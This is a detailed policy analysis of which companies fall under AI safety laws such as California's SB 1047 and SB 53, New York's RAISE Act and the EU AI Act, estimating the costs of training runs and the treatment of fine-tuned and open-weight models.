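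Fine-tuning had a separate dollar test, which legislators added late. In the June text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model, whatever the cost. Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed this out when Wiener said that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum. Under the assumptions above, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the minimum would have exempted no one unless the hourly price fell below 48 cents. The compute threshold already excluded ordinary fine-tuning from this part of the definition.

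### Do early-stage startups spend $100 million on a model?

Wiener's opponents also denied that $100 million was a high bar. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in its August letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that "even early-stage AI startups have training costs that routinely exceed this threshold". If that were true, the cost test would have protected hardly any company that trained its own models.

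As evidence, the firm wrote that many startups, including several in its own portfolio, had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training, and it cited a Wall Street Journal article about investors putting large sums into AI startups. It did not name a startup that had spent $100 million on training or give the cost of any startup's model.

The amount a startup has raised is a poor measure of whether the bill covered it. Investors' money has to pay for salaries, offices, data, failed experiments and the computers that serve customers, often for several years and several models, but the bill counted only the cost of compute for one model. Even a startup that raised $100 million and spent it all on a single run would get only 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP at $2 an hour, which is below the compute threshold. At that price, it would have to spend $139 million on one model to be covered.

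Compute estimates for models released by startups and larger companies give a better idea of the cost. The costs in the table all assume a price of $2 an hour for the chip assumed above.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 (2023) | Just over 10^25 | $14 million |
| Inkling (2026) | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| Kimi K3 (2026), if trained on as many tokens as Inkling | 2.8 × 10^25 | $39 million |
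| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | $53 million |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | $208 million |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | $639 million |

These figures are rough. In 2023 chips cost more to rent and many developers still used slower ones, so the first estimate is probably too low. But even at three times the price, Inflection-2 would have cost about $42 million. Inflection had announced a $1.3 billion funding round five months before it released the model, which shows that a company can raise far more than a training run costs. Mistral, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed, is a more direct comparison. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that the company's flagship model had cost less than €20 million to train.

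One of the firm's investments, xAI, did fit its description. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), the firm had backed xAI as well as Mistral and Character.AI. xAI's Grok-3 would have cost more than $100 million at any plausible price for compute, so SB 1047 would have covered it. But xAI is only one young company, with billions of dollars from investors, so its example doesn't show that spending on this scale is routine.

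The disagreement is partly about what counts as a startup. Andreessen Horowitz argued that even well-funded startups have little left for lawyers after paying for compute, and cited an article about OpenAI's expected loss of $5 billion in 2024. If OpenAI is a startup, then SB 1047 covered startups, and Wiener's phrase "only large labs, not startups" was wrong. But few readers of the letter would have thought of OpenAI when the firm wrote about early-stage companies. The claim that the bill covered those companies has no support in the letter and conflicts with what is known about the models.

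### From spending to revenue

Wiener's 8 July 2025 draft of SB 53 had a compute threshold but no cost or revenue test. The working group that Newsom set up after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill had recommended compute as an easy-to-apply first filter and warned that monetary cost is hard to calibrate across different developers. In his statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, Wiener described the companies above 10^26 operations as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so he evidently thought the compute threshold already excluded small companies.

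The committee was less sure, and on 16 July it proposed an additional test of $100 million in annual revenue, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Wiener agreed. The figure came from a proposal for transparency rules that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. This is some evidence against the suspicion that large laboratories write rules to hold back their rivals, since one of them suggested the figure used to exempt smaller rivals.

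Legislators raised the figure to $500 million in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) describes the increase as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. The same amendments classed any company above the compute threshold as a "frontier developer", with lighter duties for those with too little revenue to count as "large".

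The September amendments helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but those with less lost a complete exemption. In the July version, all the developer's duties fell on "large developers", which had to meet both the compute and revenue tests. A startup with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue of $50 million would have had no duties. Under the final law, the same startup must publish a short report about each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

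The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes a coalition led by the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, as writing that the bill "would impose no burden on smaller companies". That is correct for the overwhelming majority of companies, which train no model with anywhere near 10^26 FLOP, but it overlooks companies with plenty of investment, a very large model and few customers.

New York adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold in a 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act. The act as passed in June 2025 defined a large developer by its spending on compute for frontier models, with a lower cost test for models distilled from larger ones. A laboratory with no revenue that spent $300 million of its investors' money on one model above 10^26 operations would have had the full set of duties. Under the amendment, such a laboratory has lighter duties until its revenue exceeds the threshold.

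Revenue is easier to establish than the market price of a training run, since companies keep audited accounts, and it is a sensible measure of whether a company can afford a compliance department. But it is only loosely related to danger, and a rich company stays covered even when computing is cheap. If Google trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at $1 an hour, the run would cost about $83 million, so SB 1047 would not have applied to it, but SB 53 would apply in full.

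### Companies above 10^26 with little revenue

SB 53 counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Because affiliates count, a large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI research into a subsidiary with no sales. A fast-growing startup keeps the lighter duties for a while after its revenue passes $500 million, since the test uses the preceding year's revenue.

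Anthropic, for example, has said that its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, up from about $100 million a year before. If it grew at a steady rate, its sales for calendar year 2024 were roughly $390 million. If SB 53 had been in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company might therefore have counted as a small frontier developer, provided that the model's training used more than 10^26 operations. By August 2025, Anthropic put its annualized revenue at more than $5 billion, so it was clearly a large developer when the law took effect in January 2026.

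xAI went through a similar change even faster. It had only begun to sell access to its models in late 2024, and on its own it was probably well below $500 million in revenue when it released Grok-3. In March 2025 it bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, whose advertising sales are far above that amount. xAI thus entered 2026 as a large developer mainly because of a business that has little to do with training models. OpenAI, with revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 according to press reports, was never close to the boundary.

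No company is publicly known to have been above 10^26 operations and below $500 million in annual revenue when the law took effect. The companies most likely to join this group are laboratories that raise billions of dollars before they have much to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build large open models. Either would join the group by starting a training run above the threshold, since SB 53 also covers developers who intend to use that much compute. Thinking Machines and Moonshot could also join, but Thinking Machines' Inkling is far below 10^26 operations and Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably is too.

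The think tank Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That number is plausible, but the same page wrongly puts the law's compute threshold several orders of magnitude above any current training run. Grok-3's training had already used more than four times the threshold, and GPT-4's, from 2023, was within a factor of ten of it. The five companies that Brookings names all have revenue in the billions, and none needs the protection of the $500 million revenue test.

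### Universities and small firms

The cost test in SB 1047 applied to charities and private universities as well as companies. The bill defined a "person" to include associations and any other nongovernmental organization, and it had no exemption for research. A nonprofit that spent $139 million on a model would have had the same duties as Google. The definition apparently left out state universities, because they are part of government. In practice, no university could pay for a training run of that size.

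New York's RAISE Act, as passed, excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of a large developer when they were doing academic research. SB 53 has no such exclusion. Some private universities take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, and on a literal reading of SB 53, such a university would become a large frontier developer if it ever trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

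Both of Wiener's bills also called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and startups cheaper access to chips. SB 53 requires the plan by 1 January 2027 if the legislature funds it. The Senate Rules Committee reports a state estimate of $2.5 million for preparing the plan, which would pay for consultants and staff. Building a cluster large enough to be useful to a company training its own models would cost far more.

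An earlier draft of SB 1047 offered a more immediate benefit to startups that buy access to other companies' models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the June 2024 text, developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters would have had to publish uniform prices and could not have discriminated unlawfully between customers. Cluster operators could still have given discounts to universities and public bodies. Legislators dropped this protection for startups before final passage, the same summer that the startups' investors were calling the bill a gift to large companies.

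### Marc Andreessen and the "two or three companies"

The most serious accusation about federal policy comes from Marc Andreessen, who says that he and Ben Horowitz, his co-founder at Andreessen Horowitz, met privately with senior White House staff in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had described a future of "two or three companies" under government control and had said not to start startups at all, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that they had said "don't fund AI startups". He cited the meetings as a reason for endorsing Trump.

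TechCrunch cautioned that nobody knew how the other participants would recall the discussion, or even who they were. It also noted that Andreessen had published a manifesto against AI regulation in June 2023, almost a year before the meetings. His firm's startups gave him a financial interest in the outcome. His position was not purely that of small companies, since he has long sat on Meta's board, as Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* points out.

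Weiss later asked Sam Altman about Andreessen's account. Altman replied, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said that OpenAI and other companies had met with the administration, but that nobody had ever proposed allowing only a few companies to build AI. He also said that rules that reduced competition would be "a very bad thing", and that safety rules should affect only OpenAI and a small handful of others.

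Altman's denial is useful evidence about the meetings he attended, but it cannot establish what officials told Andreessen in other meetings. Altman also had a reason to reject the story, since OpenAI would have been one of the favoured companies. Still, a plan to run the industry through two or three firms would presumably have required some discussion with them.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, confirmed on The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that he had met Andreessen once. When Klein asked whether the account matched their conversation, Buchanan did not say yes or no. He said that Andreessen had raised concerns about startups and competition, and he defended the administration's record on both. He also said that the growing scale of training was pushing the industry towards big companies, and that the administration had been working against this.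 Both men could be sincere if Andreessen took a prediction that only a few companies could afford the largest models as a sign that the administration wanted that result, though this is only a guess.

In March 2026, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote "True" in response to a video of Andreessen's account of the meeting. MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy group's site, reported that the post drew nearly 60 million views. Sacks had not worked in Biden's White House, and his agreement adds no new testimony about the meeting.

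The order Biden signed seven months before the meeting does not resemble the plan Andreessen described. It did not require a licence to develop AI, limit the number of companies or stop anyone from founding or funding one. It mainly required developers to report on models above thresholds that no known language model had reached. Buchanan said the sharing of safety tests applied only to "the top couple labs".

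The order's section on competition, by contrast, was meant to help smaller firms. It directed federal agencies to look for ways to stop dominant firms from using their control of chips, computing power and data against competitors. The Commerce Department was to make its semiconductor programmes more accessible to startups, and the Small Business Administration was to offer up to $2 million in prize money to accelerators that taught small firms about AI. Another section launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers access to computing and data. These measures were modest, and the $2 million was only a fiftieth of SB 1047's cost threshold for a training run.

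None of this can disprove what Andreessen says he heard. In the recording Klein played, Andreessen attributed the plan to a second Biden term, and a 2023 order is weak evidence of what officials intended to do in 2025. But no known document sets out such a plan, and the policy Biden actually adopted let startups below the thresholds train and release models without reporting to anyone.

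## Who answers for a modified model

If the rules cover anyone who modifies a model, as some claim, they could affect many more companies than the thresholds for original training runs do, because far more startups adapt a large model than train one from scratch.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that people who modify a model can make it more capable or weaken its safety features, which can defeat rules aimed only at the original developer. One remedy they discuss is to put duties directly on modifiers. California and the EU both did this, but only for modifiers who use a great deal of compute.

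### Developers and derivatives in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 divided modified models into two groups. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model heavily enough became the developer of a new covered model. Lesser changes produced a "covered model derivative". The final text listed four kinds: an unmodified copy, a copy changed by means other than fine-tuning, a copy with a limited amount of fine-tuning, and a copy combined with other software. The bill used "fine-tuning" in its usual sense, so connecting a model to a search engine was a modification but not fine-tuning.

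The amount of fine-tuning that produced a new model changed twice.

| Text of SB 1047 | Fine-tuning that made a new model |
|---|---|
| Before the June 2024 committee amendments | More than 25% of the compute used to train the original |
| June 2024 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final, August 2024 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million |

For a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, the percentage and the fixed number give nearly the same threshold, but they diverge as models grow. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the percentage threshold would have been a quarter of that, or 2.5 × 10^26, and a company fine-tuning the model would have reached the fixed threshold with about an eighth as much compute. However, a fixed number is easier to apply. Under the percentage rule, a startup had to know how much compute the original developer had used, and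 the earlier draft made that developer supply enough information to work it out.

The earlier draft also defined "developer" much more loosely, as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, excluding end users and companies that built applications on other people's models. From June on, a developer was someone who performed the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning above the threshold.

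The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that the June threshold was too high. Responsibility for a model "switches over" to the fine-tuner at that point, the committee explained, so the original developer would have to answer for changes that took up to nearly a third of the original compute. For comparison, the committee cited leaked specifications that said OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that its models' behaviour started to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens.

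Fine-tuning even a 400-billion-parameter model for one pass over 200,000 tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^17 operations, which costs less than a dollar at $2 per chip-hour. A compute threshold for fine-tuning therefore spares small companies, but it is a poor measure of whether a change is dangerous.

The committee responded by letting the new Frontier Model Division change the fine-tuning threshold from 2027. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* objected that the division could change it arbitrarily and force even small teams to hire auditors. "Arbitrarily" was too strong, since the June text required the division to follow technical developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. But the worry was reasonable, because the bill did not yet protect fine-tuners who spent below a minimum amount, and the committee's own evidence supported a lower threshold.

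### Modifying a model "in any way"

Andreessen Horowitz made a broader claim in its letter of 2 August 2024. It noted that the definition of a derivative had no compute or cost threshold for modifications other than fine-tuning, and concluded from this that the law would in practice apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", including startups that relied on open models.

A startup that connected a covered model to a search engine would have made a derivative, but this would not have made it a developer. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor and file statements of compliance. Those duties mentioned derivatives because the original developer had to consider what could happen to copies of its model, which concerns that developer's liability.

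The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the final text, lists the few others with obligations. Operators of large computing clusters had to check on customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. Contractors and subcontractors of developers could not retaliate against whistleblowers. A startup might have fallen into the second group if it did contract work for a large laboratory, but modifying a model would not have put it there.

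The firm had a stronger case when it complained that the June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Few startups could have paid for 3 × 10^25 operations, but regulators could later have lowered the compute threshold, and no minimum cost would have limited how far.

Wiener's amendments fixed that problem two weeks after the letter. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explained at the time in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no obligations, and that no agency could change that figure.

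The amendments also settled what happened when several people fine-tuned the same model in turn. Someone who downloads an open model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had. Calvin wrote that a person would take on duties only if they alone performed the full threshold amount of fine-tuning. If one company added 2 × 10^25 operations and another downloaded the result and added 2 × 10^25 more, neither would have been a developer under the bill. Calvin argued that ordinary legal principles would prevent companies from planning such a split to avoid the law. The bill's definition of a "person" also included groups acting in concert.

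### Mozilla and the $10 million floor

Some open-source groups were still unhappy. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported on 4 September that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the $10 million category could apply to many small open-source developers without the money of Google or Microsoft.

This claim is hard to accept given the bill's final text. The bill applied to a fine-tuner only if they passed both the compute threshold and the $10 million cost threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, spending $10 million buys only about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the compute threshold. The original model also had to be a covered model, and no openly released model was close to large enough.

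Mozilla's published objections were mostly about who would control the compute threshold. In a letter of 8 August with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, Mozilla (2024) warned that startups, researchers and universities would soon pass the existing thresholds, and asked for clear rules on updating them. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued after the bill passed, repeated the concern about the new Board of Frontier Models. This is a better argument, because if officials had cut the fine-tuning threshold sharply, the $10 million floor would have been the only remaining protection.

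For a model with 400 billion parameters, $10 million pays for training on about 3 trillion more tokens, which is a major project. The $10 million floor might not have protected a volunteer group that received a large donation of computing time, because the bill would have counted the donation at market rates. Mozilla's fear was plausible for a few unusual charities, but not for "many small" developers.

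As with the $100 million test, the $10 million floor would have exempted more fine-tuners as computing prices fell. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. If the cost halved every year from $42 million in mid-2024, it would be about $7 million by then, and some fine-tuners above the compute threshold would have been exempt.

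### A gap in the final text

The August amendments also left an oddity in section 22602(f)(3), the clause on fine-tuned derivatives. In June, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Everything above that was a new covered model, so the two categories fitted together. In August, the drafters added the phrase about costs exceeding $10 million to both definitions. Read literally, the final text then worked like this:

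| Fine-tuning compute | Costs $10 million or less | Costs more than $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither category | Derivative |
| Above 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither category | New covered model |

A $1 million fine-tune, the kind a startup might carry out, was therefore neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. This was almost certainly unintended. If the clause was meant to cover everything short of a new model, it should have included fine-tuning that fell below *either* threshold.

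Calvin's overview does not explain the wording. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The law firm Pillsbury also included fine-tuned models without mentioning a minimum cost, and thezvi wrote that the original developer would remain responsible for fine-tunes under $10 million. All three read the bill as though the extra phrase were not there. The phrase is most likely a drafting mistake.

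A court could have found ways around this gap. Most fine-tuned models end up inside a product, and a copy "combined with other software" was a derivative regardless of cost. A judge might also have reasoned that a fine-tuned copy of a covered model is still a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Whichever reading the court adopted, a startup that spent $1 million on fine-tuning would not have been a developer. The gap mattered to the original developer, whose duties depended on it, and to anyone harmed by the modified model.

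### Europe's one-third rule

Under the EU AI Act, fine-tuning may create a new general-purpose model, but the Act does not specify how much fine-tuning is enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this for "downstream modifiers", those who change another developer's model. As Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains, the Commission treats modifiers as providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It takes the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

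Ordinary further training of the whole model doesn't change the parameter count, so a modifier passes the one-third threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion new tokens, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a single threshold would have been stricter for people who modify large models.

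Original developers often keep their compute secret. If a modifier does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed number:

- If the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, the limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The second number is surprisingly low. On the 70-billion-parameter model, a startup would reach it after about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion, so the upstream developer's secrecy would have cut the startup's allowance by a factor of 63. A competent startup can usually avoid this by estimating the base model's training compute from its parameter count and a rough number of tokens, but it still has a good reason to choose a base model with decent documentation.

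The Commission's first proposal was much stricter. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes a fixed limit of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for modifiers. A startup fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model would have exceeded that limit after about 7 billion tokens, an amount within reach of a small company with specialized data. The final guidelines raised the limit for that model 700-fold. If the Commission had kept its draft, the complaint about modifiers would have been largely right in Europe.

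Modifiers who pass the one-third threshold usually have limited duties. They must document their changes, and their copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data they added. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* predicts that modifiers will become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". It also warns that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The guidelines still offer considerable reassurance, because the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement of the Act on them.

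Modifiers face much heavier duties if the original is a systemic-risk model. A modifier who uses more than one-third of the original's training compute becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission, assess the model's serious risks and reduce them. If Inkling counts as a systemic-risk model, another company would take on all these duties after adding about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training, which costs roughly $5 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is a lot of fine-tuning, but a well-funded startup can afford it.

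### Later training in California and distillation in New York

SB 53 has no category for derivative models. Its threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the total used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to the enacted text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A laboratory therefore cannot stay under the threshold by training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adding 2 × 10^25 more as "fine-tuning".

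A startup takes on no duties by fine-tuning someone else's frontier model for an afternoon. Under this counting rule, a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train is still above the threshold after the startup modifies it. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to exceed the threshold, and the startup has used far less.

The two definitions fit together less well when several companies train a model. Suppose one company releases the weights of a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and another trains it further with 10^25. The total is above 10^26, but neither company has used that much itself. On the most natural reading, the law covers the model, but neither company is a frontier developer responsible for it. The attorney general might argue that the second company inherits the first one's total, since the counting rule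 mentions changes to a "preceding foundation model".

The counting rule remains in force, but no open-weight model is publicly known to have been trained with close to 10^26 FLOP. If Kimi K3 took about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a company building on it would have to spend another $100 million on compute to reach that threshold.

New York's legislature tried to cover distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model has its own weights, so it is not a copy, and SB 1047's list of derivatives did not include it. Under the RAISE Act as first passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model could itself count as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million.

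The act's duties fell on large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models as well as meeting the $5 million test. The $5 million figure looked threatening by itself because many startups can raise that much, but a startup that spent $6 million on each distilled model would have had to make 17 to qualify. The $5 million test very probably disappeared in March 2026, when New York replaced its cost tests with SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds. Even if part of the clause remains, the revenue test limits who has the heavier duties.

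### A small fine-tune under every rule

Suppose a startup downloads the same 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens of legal documents. The fine-tuning takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 290 chip-hours. The computing costs a little under $600.

| Rule | Level that matters for the modifier | How far below it the startup is |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, with no separate test for modifiers | About 240,000 times |
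| SB 1047, before June 2024 | 25% of the original compute, here 1.6 × 10^24 | About 3,800 times |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | 3 × 10^25 | About 71,000 times |
| SB 1047, final | 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | About 71,000 times in compute and 17,000 in cost |
| EU draft, April 2025 | 3 × 10^21 | About 7 times |
| EU guidelines, original compute known | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5,000 times |
| EU guidelines, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 80 times |
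| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 10^26 | About 240,000 times |
| RAISE Act as passed, if the startup were distilling | $5 million for the model and $100 million in total | About 8,600 times below the first figure |

To reach SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold with this model, the startup would have to train on about 71 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as the original developer used. Even then, the bill's fine-tuning clause would not have applied, because the original model was too small to be a covered model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion training tokens would have been just large enough. Fine-tuning that model on the same billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, 1/12,500 of the threshold, and cost about $3,300.

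### Heavy training on a downloaded model

Some startups do far more than this. Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor and has raised billions of dollars, launched a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch post did not name the model Cursor had started from, which was Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, and congratulated Cursor on its "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training".

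In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This can use an enormous amount of compute because the model has to generate all those attempts. Cursor's later model, Composer 2.5, also began with Kimi K2.5's weights and added further training on code and more reinforcement learning, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

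Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens in all, which implies about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is far too little to make K2.5 a covered model under SB 1047, so the bill's fine-tuning clause would not have applied to Cursor, however much training Cursor added. Under SB 53, Cursor would become a frontier developer only if it used more than 10^26 operations itself, which would cost about $139 million.

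The European threshold, one-third of the original model's compute, is much closer. For Kimi K2.5, that is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $2.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. Reinforcement learning usually runs less efficiently than ordinary training, so the true cost would be higher, but Cursor could easily afford it. Moonshot's statement gives no figure for Cursor's training, so it does not show whether Composer 2 passed the threshold. It quite possibly did, given Cursor's wealth and its "high-compute" training.

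If Cursor added more than about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the finished model's total would also exceed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would then probably presume that the finished model posed systemic risk, even though Kimi K2.5 was below that threshold.

Cursor could reply that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that the company had trained it only on code and that it "won't be able to write poems" (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*). The guidelines do exclude models that are competent only at a narrow set of tasks. But Kimi K2.5 is a general model, and more training on code would not normally erase everything else it had learned. Regulators would want to test Composer 2 rather than rely on Sanger's description.

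Cursor also did its reinforcement learning on a platform run by another company, Fireworks AI. This probably does not shift responsibility to Fireworks, because the Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it and markets that model under its own name. If Composer 2 is a general-purpose model, Cursor's changes used more than one-third of the original model's training compute, and total training compute stayed below 10^25 floating-point operations, Cursor must document its own changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added.

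## Liability and shutdown duties for released weights

A startup that lightly fine-tuned someone else's model would have had no duties under SB 1047, but the company that released the model would have had to consider what the startup, or a criminal, might do with a copy. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block customers and withdraw the model, but it loses these controls once it publishes the weights.

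Open-source developers built their best argument against the bill on this difference. Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. A developer cannot monitor, correct or recall copies of weights that it has published.
2. Anyone with a copy can cheaply remove its safeguards.
3. SB 1047 still held the original developer responsible for modified copies.
4. No precaution before release could reliably satisfy that responsibility.
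5. Careful companies would therefore stop publishing weights.

Nobody seriously disputed that published weights cannot be recalled. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, pointed out in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024) that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in the previous month. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, agreed that nobody can switch off every copy of an open model and considered this one of the dangers of releasing it. Removing safeguards is also cheap. The Assembly privacy committee thought 200,000 tokens were enough to change a model's behaviour, and training on that many would cost less than a dollar. The other steps in the argument depend on what the bill required.

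### What a developer had to do before release

The bill's safety duties concerned "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
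- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The California Legislature's final text did not say how many deaths or injuries counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm that the developer did not cause or "materially enable" by creating, storing, using or releasing the model, and harm done by a larger software system to which the model did not materially contribute.

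Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer then had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place for both the model and its derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

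Several duties in SB 1047 applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled, including the duties to secure them against hackers and report safety incidents. The duty to install safeguards and the ban on risky releases had no such limit. The critics were therefore right that the bill made developers responsible for copies outside their control.

The bill did not require developers to guarantee that nothing would go wrong, and legislators made its standard easier to meet as they revised the text. Before June 2024, a developer seeking an exemption from most duties had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. The California Legislature's draft of 5 June required "reasonable assurance" instead and added that this did not mean practical certainty. In August, legislators changed the standard to "reasonable care", which Calvin described as the care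 a reasonable person would have taken in that situation.

Only the attorney general could sue under the bill. A developer faced civil penalties if its violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation carried a maximum penalty of 10% of the market cost of the computing used to train the model, and later violations carried a maximum of 30%. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and an injunction.

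The penalty clause did not require the harm to be a critical harm. As written, it would have applied if a developer skipped its safety tests and this led to a $5 million loss.

The bill would have voided any contract term that waived a developer's liability for a violation, or shifted it to someone else, in exchange for access to the model. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but that would have been no defence. The same clause would have protected startups, because a large developer could not have required them to pay its damages as a condition of downloading its model.

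### Could an open developer comply?

Brooks mainly objected that the duty to implement "administrative, technical, and physical" protections against misuse and modification was incompatible with open release. This was the wrong clause to object to, because the final text required *cybersecurity* protections, and only for the model itself and derivatives "controlled by the developer".

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher and entrepreneur, quoted an earlier version of the clause in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, with an ellipsis where those last words belong. The clause already included the limit in June, according to the summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The duty to install safeguards would have been a much better example for both men.

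Brooks also objected that developers would have to trace a model's actions back to the model, which he compared to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure such tracing "to the extent reasonably possible", so a developer that explained why it could not trace copies on strangers' computers would have had a good defence.

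Brooks's more serious charge was that developers had to guarantee that a model could not cause $500 million of losses, even after "sophisticated bad actors" spent $10 million modifying it. The bill did not require a guarantee, but on the usual reading it did keep the original developer responsible for copies fine-tuned at a cost of up to $10 million.

The Assembly committee similarly doubted that developers could guarantee a model's safety up to the fine-tuning threshold in the June text, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." A lower threshold would have relieved companies such as Meta of their duties sooner, but only by passing those duties to those who fine-tuned their models, possibly including startups.

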